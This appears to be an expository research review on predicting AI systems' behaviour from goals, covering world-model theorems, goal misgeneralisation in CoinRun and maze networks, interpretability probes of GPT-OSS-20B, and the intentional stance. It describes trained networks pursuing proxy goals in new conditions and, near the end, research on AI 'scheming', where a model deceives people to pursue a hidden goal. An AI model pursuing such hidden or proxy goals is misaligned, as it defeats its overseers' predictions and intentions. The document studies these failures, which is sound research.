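The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door with probability *P* each time it pushes, and an observer wants to find *P* from the robot's behaviour. The observer tells the robot to push ten times and open the door either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The goal is worded so that the robot's actions show which option it is pursuing. A perfect robot picks the more likely option. When *r* is 0, the more likely option is almost certainly "more than *r*". As the observer raises *r*, the robot eventually switches to "at most *r*".

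If *P* is 0.7, the chance of opening the door more than six times is 65 percent, and the chance of more than seven is 38 percent. The robot therefore switches when *r* reaches 7, and the observer can infer that *P* is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to 0.694 to 0.704. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, so the observer learns less. With δ = 0.2, a switch at 7 out of 10 puts *P* between about 0.62 and 0.76.

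The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Even a versatile agent may know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.2, the error can be as large as 0.005, five times the probability. An event that happened once in a thousand tries during training may be common in the new conditions, and the theorem does not guarantee that the agent is prepared for it.

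Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that don't meet its main condition. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

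The older *good regulator theorem* is often cited as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy isn't random. A controller that takes the same action in every state would meet that condition.

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem proves the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, just as a lookup table can play perfect Connect Four. The theorem also concerns the true probabilities, whereas someone predicting an agent may be more interested in its mistakes. The researchers show that the same method recovers an agent's own beliefs if the agent does nearly as well as possible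 *by its own model*. If Wei Dai's robot could take new goals, an observer might use this method to discover that it believes shooting always removes blue.

### Testing the practical consequence

These results support the rule of thumb that a system's success in varied contexts and at varied goals, but not in just one narrow context, is evidence that predictions from its goal will carry over to new conditions.

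Testing a system in varied contexts is more likely to expose a proxy rule than repeating a test in one context. Suppose a system follows a proxy rule that gives the right action in half of all contexts. If we test it ten times in one context where the rule works, it will pass every time. If we test it in ten contexts chosen at random, its chance of passing every test is 1 in 1,024.

The rule of thumb can be checked against systems whose behaviour we already know.

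| System | Earlier success | New condition | Does the goal still predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser robot | Shot blue objects among grey ones | White gauze | No |
| Connect Four robot | Won from many positions | An unfamiliar position | Usually |
| Connect Four robot | Won from many positions | A hand blocks the board | No |
| Rats that earned 100 pellets | Pressed a lever for food | The food becomes unpleasant | Yes |
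| Rats that earned 500 pellets | Pressed a lever for food | The food becomes unpleasant | No |
| Medical AI | Chose the best treatment in training | A drug fixes blood pressure | The data can't show |

The earlier contexts need to vary in the same respect as the new one differs from them. The Connect Four robot's earlier contexts varied widely, but only in the positions on the board, which didn't help predict what it would do when somebody's hand was in the way. The medical AI was perfect in training, but too few of its patients there had the blood pressure that the drug would give everyone.

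The two groups of rats had the same kind of narrow success, but the goal carried over for only one of them. Narrow success therefore doesn't show whether a goal description will fail in new conditions. An experimenter has to find that out in some other way, as Adams did by making the food unpleasant.

Variety of goals is also no substitute for variety of contexts. Suppose a robot has learned that pressing a button turns on a warning light and an alarm. It could do every task in the building that involves the light, the alarm or both without knowing whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. But if somebody disconnects the light, the robot needs to know which triggers the other to predict whether the alarm will still sound. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt and conclude that adapting to new environments requires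 strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

Versatility makes a system more likely to pursue *some* goal effectively, but it doesn't show which goal the system will pursue when nobody is giving it instructions. If the predictor has attributed the wrong goal, the system may competently do something the predictor didn't expect. This can happen in goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system keeps its skills in a new context but uses them to pursue a different goal.

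### What the theorems leave out

Both papers fix the list of variables in advance. Bellot and colleagues describe the training and new environments with the same variables, and Richens and colleagues use a fixed set of states. Model splintering often adds a distinction that wasn't on the list. Someone whose variables include "blue or not blue" but not "solid or projected" can't describe the change from objects to holograms, so they can't calculate a bound for it.

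Real agents rarely see all of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden part to be as versatile as one that sees everything.

The assumption that a world model guides the system matters most for simple machines. Bellot and colleagues use the model only to represent a system's decisions and make no claim about the system's internals, so their bounds can apply to a machine that doesn't plan. But the machine's decisions in the new conditions must still match what some accurate model of the training conditions would recommend, and a machine that follows a rule may not meet this requirement.

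Suppose a hospital uses a program that has given nearly all its patients treatment B and has tried A on a few. Blood pressure was 1 in 95 percent of the patients, and in that group B cured 90 percent of those who received it and A cured 60 percent. B's 30-point lead is far more than the 5 or so points the bound requires. An observer would therefore predict that the program won't give A to patients whose blood pressure a second drug sets to 1. But the program contains the instruction "if the patient takes a second drug, give A", which has never run because no earlier patient took one. The program will give all the new patients A. Its record is identical to that of a system that works out which treatment cures more people and chooses it, so the observer could discover the difference only by reading the program or trying it on a patient who takes the second drug.

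## Predicting trained networks, whose code can be run but not easily read

Reading the hospital program's code can reveal its hidden instruction, but it rarely helps with a neural network, because nobody wrote the network's instructions. A network passes its input through layers of multiplications and additions, and its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets more reward or makes fewer errors.

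### Running the weights and reading them

The code that programmers write for a network is usually short and clear, but it mostly describes the layers. The same code can produce very different behaviour with different weights, so for prediction the weights are part of the program. Anyone with the code, the weights and the input can run the network and get its exact output. If the network samples its actions at random, running it gives the exact probability of each action.

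Reading the weights can work for a tiny network. A single artificial neuron could follow the laser robot's rule by giving every blue value the same weight, ignoring red and green, and firing when the total is high enough. An engineer would soon recognise this as an average of the blue values. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need at least 40 days to work out one of its moves, and would still not know what it would do from the next square.

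Two networks can also have the same policy but different weights. Reordering the 100 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. There are about 10^158 possible orders. This may be partly why Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers couldn't tell from raw weights which task a network had learned.

Engineers who want to read a policy can train it as a more readable model, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple tests. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a tree trained in an environment where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that layout, but readers could see from its tests that it had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and finding the goal. With an ordinary network, people usually discover this by moving the goal and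 running the network again.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it on 100,000 generated levels (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Only the coin gave a reward, and in every training level it lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin in a random place the player could reach.

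The networks still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues present this as one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had both fitted every training level, so nobody could have told, even from a complete recording of successful training runs, which goal would predict the networks' behaviour in the test.

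A network that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often a network would collect an invisible coin. The trained networks missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, and may therefore not have ignored it completely.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their network got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50 percent. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the network was aiming for the coin. The network had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably survived long enough to run into more coins. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

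The same team tried to correct the goal with ACE, an algorithm owned by their company, Aligned AI. ACE used images from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin reward and the network trained further, it got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. The comparison with the standard network is not quite fair, because that network never trained on the new levels. The result is also harder to check because ACE is proprietary.

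"Go to the right" is still ambiguous, because the networks might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through. The network kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it does so more than about 97 percent of the time.

The critic, the part of the network that rates situations, gave its highest ratings just before the wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. An engineer who treated those ratings as the network's goal would have made a different prediction, that the network would stop at the wall.

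A network may also fail in new levels because it has lost its skills. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if a goal still describes the behaviour better than a rule does. They compared the two descriptions using Orseau and colleagues' method, which they tried on artificial paths through a grid. The odds were about 8 million to 1 in favour of a goal for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position. They were about 14 to 1 in favour of a rule for a path that wandered at random unless it met a memorised route.

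### How much variety training needs

Training on more varied levels can prevent the error. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made networks pursue it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, and their network then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

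Other tasks need more than a little variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. When they widened the area where the cheese could appear, the networks kept using its usual location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy for networks to pursue the intended goal. They varied the share from 0.001 to 10 percent. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training produced networks that went to the corner until about 10 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1 percent of levels was enough to stop networks from pursuing the dish. They note that Langosco and colleagues had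 not tested shares between 0 and 2 percent.

If a proxy and the intended goal rarely lead to different behaviour, training may not correct a network that pursues the proxy. Suppose every level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in 1 percent of levels. A network that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore leave the network pursuing the proxy.

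To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the network on the levels where it has the most *regret*, meaning that it falls furthest short of the best possible policy. A network that pursues the proxy can have a regret close to 1 in a level where the cheese is away from the corner, so the method will repeatedly select that level for training. They prove that if the largest average regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, the network's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of the same levels.

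Real training only approximates this. In the corner maze, every version of the method prevented the error when 1 percent of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a game where the player collects keys to open chests, one version did worse than standard training. It estimated the best possible reward in each level from the best result so far, and good results were rare where chests were scarce. The method also needs a way to reach levels that reveal the error. Selecting levels won't help if the designers' simulator never moves the coin and nothing in the training can change that.

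A predictor who knows only that 2 percent of the training levels were different can't tell which goal the network learned, because that also depends on the task and the training method.

### Predicting from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict how networks would behave in new conditions from the goals the networks had been trained on. They trained 298 networks in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and later trained many of them on a different object. They then tested each network on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

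Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network. The scores correctly predicted which of two objects a network would reach more often for about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences among new objects. A goal description can therefore work in new conditions even when the goal isn't the one the designer intended.

To predict the scores, Brown and Young used a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and training changes colour and shape equally. The model then gives these values:

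| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the network already values red at 2 when it starts training on the red ring. The ring starts 2 points short of the target, so training adds 1 point to its colour and 1 to its shape. This raises the red ring's value to 4 and the red cross's to 5. In a maze containing both, the model predicts that the network will reach the cross *e* times (about 2.7 times) as often as the ring, even though the latest training rewarded only the ring.

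Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted numbers for all the networks combined, while each network has 4.8 million weights. When fitted only to networks with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of networks with two. A version that used only the latest stage did clearly worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

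Their networks tended to follow shape more than colour when the two pointed to different objects. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze. They trained a network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Both teams used the same type of network and the same training algorithm. The feature that networks follow in one experiment may therefore not be the one they follow in the next. Brown and Young note that they tested only short training histories in simple mazes, and trained each network only once.

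### Finding the cheese inside a network

Looking inside a network can sometimes help decide between a rule and a goal. Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The researchers first looked for a pattern in the network's behaviour across about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separate. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time. A formula using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the network's choice even when the walking distance was the same. This would be odd if the network had the goal of reaching the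 cheese and planned the shortest route to it, but less odd if it responds to cheese that appears nearby in the picture.

They then examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. About halfway through, it calculates 32,768 of them, in 128 grids called channels. Eleven of the channels had high values where the cheese was.

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in only 11 percent. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

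Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by changing a single activation. The network then often ignored the real cheese and headed for the part of the maze that matched the edit. They measured control as the typical probability that the network would take each step of the direct route to a chosen square. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even at 0.7 per step, the network would have only about a 3 percent chance of completing a ten-step route without a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

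The maze network contains something like a variable for the location of the cheese, whereas the laser robot's program has no variable for the number of blue objects. Editing the network's variable changes where it goes, so it doesn't just head for the top right whatever it sees. This doesn't show that the network plans, because a rule such as "Step towards whatever these channels mark" would pass the same tests.

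Activations that represent moves the network has not yet made would be better evidence of planning, especially if editing them changed those moves. The puzzle game Sokoban is a good setting for this because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied networks that play it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence of forward planning like that found in language models. If observers can read such a plan, they can predict several moves ahead without first working out the goal.

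### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has released, and also examined its internals. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. Others had a key but no door. A third kind had two equally short routes to the goal with a key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with the same grid without the key.

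| | Key opens a door | Key is useless | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The assumption that the model is trying to reach the goal square predicts the outcome well in the first two kinds of grid, but it doesn't predict that the model will sometimes collect a useless key. When the key was useless, 75 percent of the model's non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Such moves made up less than 3 percent of the total, and some would have gone that way by chance, since in open space two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to any given square.

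The 67.3 percent figure is harder to interpret because Arghal and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include how often the model took the same route when there was no key. The model might favour that route for another reason, such as a tendency to move right before moving down. If it took the route 65 percent of the time without a key, the key made almost no difference. If it had no preference between the routes, we would expect about 50 percent, and 67 or more out of 100 independent runs would be very unlikely by chance.

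They also conclude that the key lowered the success rate. But with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is four runs, which could easily be due to chance.

The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests behaved similarly. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the networks still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The training levels explain this behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues can only conjecture that training led GPT-OSS-20B to associate keys with progress in games. Their conjecture is plausible but hard to check for a model trained on so much text.

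### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues trained *probes* to find out what GPT-OSS-20B represents about the grid. These are small classifiers that predict what is in each square from some of the model's activations. The better type of probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It usually identified the squares containing the model and the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. It was much less accurate about walls.

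The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether wrong moves made sense given what the model seemed to believe. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That may be true, but even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 percent of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one.

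The decoded maps predicted the model's moves better than the real grid did when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal. Some of this improvement is automatic, because each extra position can only add to the moves that count as optimal. With enough beliefs to choose from, a predictor can justify almost any move, which is the same problem of trivial attribution.

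GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves. The probes identified about 75 percent of squares from activations before the reasoning and 60 percent from those after it, but their accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer plans. A probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line.

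A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the information affects the network's behavior. A probe could presumably have found knowledge of holograms in the laser robot's intelligent module, even though that module controls nothing. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some of the model's activations with ones from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed its moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, not when they edited the single layers they tried. By contrast, editing one activation was often enough to redirect the maze network. Nobody has yet shown that the activations the probes read are the ones that guide GPT-OSS-20B's moves.

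### Missing ability, weak pursuit and random error

Everitt and colleagues (2025) compare a language model's results on a task with its abilities. When a model fails, a predictor can use this method to judge whether the model lacked an ability or didn't fully use the ones it had.

Suppose a task has three steps, and separate tests show that a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If it used those abilities fully, it would complete about 73 percent of the tasks (0.9³), but it completes only 40 percent. Another model gets each step right 70 percent of the time and completes 34 percent of the tasks, the most its abilities allow. The second model performs worse but is more goal-directed, because it uses its abilities fully. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt's team found goal-directedness in language models to be measurably distinct from performance, and that it generalises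 across tasks.

The result depends on which abilities the separate tests measure. The model that completed 40 percent might do each step well but lose track of what it has already done. If the tests don't measure how well it keeps track, this missing ability will look like a lack of goal-directedness.

Errors also differ in how consistent they are. Imagine two networks that each fail in 30 percent of runs across ten mazes. The first always fails in the same three mazes and never in the others, while the second has a 30 percent chance of failing on each run, whatever the maze. Someone who works out what the three mazes have in common can predict exactly when the first network will fail, perhaps by attributing a different goal or a false belief to it. No change of goal will predict which runs the second network fails, so the best available description of it is the intended goal with a 30 percent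 error rate.

We can measure the difference by running each network many times on the same maze. If we score a failure as 1 and a success as 0, a failure rate of *p* splits into two parts:

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The term *p*² is the systematic part of the error, called squared bias, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance between runs. For the inconsistent network, these are 0.09 and 0.21, so 70 percent of its error is random. For the consistent network, *p* is either 0 or 1 in each maze, so the variance is zero and all of its error is systematic.

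GPT-OSS-20B seems to make both kinds of error. Its non-optimal moves near a useless key tend to go in one direction, which suggests a systematic cause. Its choices also varied more between runs as the grids became larger and had more walls. The densest grids have no loops and therefore only one best route, so the variation there can't come from switching between equally good routes. Adding the attraction to keys to the goal description, and raising the expected error rate for harder grids, could improve predictions.

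### Whether to take the intentional stance towards language models

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, argues that Dennett's intentional stance is the best way to explain and predict language models. According to the post, knowing about the graphics cards or the network's layers hardly helps someone get a useful answer from a model. Developers also train the model to find the solution to a task instead of writing it themselves, as they would for ordinary software. Researchers already describe models as knowing things and having goals, and the post adds that researchers have learned a lot by giving models tests from human psychology.

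The post borrows an example from Dennett, who wrote that any Martians clever enough to reach Earth must have beliefs and desires in his sense, however they work inside. By the same reasoning, a model that produces text like a person's should also be treated as having beliefs and desires. Its beliefs come from its training data, and its goal depends on the task somebody gives it.

One commenter replied that this gives us less predictive power than it seems. People can say that a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, because they already have a separate picture of how thermostats behave. In effect, the intentional stance they take towards thermostats differs from the one they take towards people. Someone who takes the stance towards a language model has to fill in many details that aren't in the word "wants", such as what the model notices, remembers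 and gets wrong.

The objection shows where the stance is likely to fail, but not that it is useless. Arghal and colleagues tested models on grids where most squares stayed hidden until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, even though its prompt included its earlier moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. The description "it wants to reach the goal and knows what it has seen" would predict a person's moves in that maze fairly well, but not these models' moves. Both models' written reasoning focused on the current position and largely neglected past moves. Adding that limit to the description would improve the predictions, though newer models may not share it.

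Another commenter questioned the post's claim that behaviour is all there is to evaluate, reading Dennett as a critic of behaviourism who expected explanations of beliefs and goals to refer to internal states as well as behaviour. The experiments on the maze network fit that view. Mini and colleagues used the idea of a goal to decide what to look for inside the network, and found evidence for part of the goal description.

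Summerfield and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the quality of the evidence. They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model supposedly deceives people to pursue a hidden goal, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Citing them, Arghal and colleagues warn that the evidence for scheming is limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or some knowledge of the mechanism.

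A supporter of the intentional stance can accept this criticism, because it applies only to badly tested attributions. Langosco and colleagues' invisible coin is the kind of control Summerfield's team asks for, since it shows how often a network would collect the coin without aiming for it. The claim that GPT-OSS-20B is drawn to keys needs the same kind of check. Arghal and colleagues have already run the model on the two-route grids without a key, so they could count how often it took the same route there.
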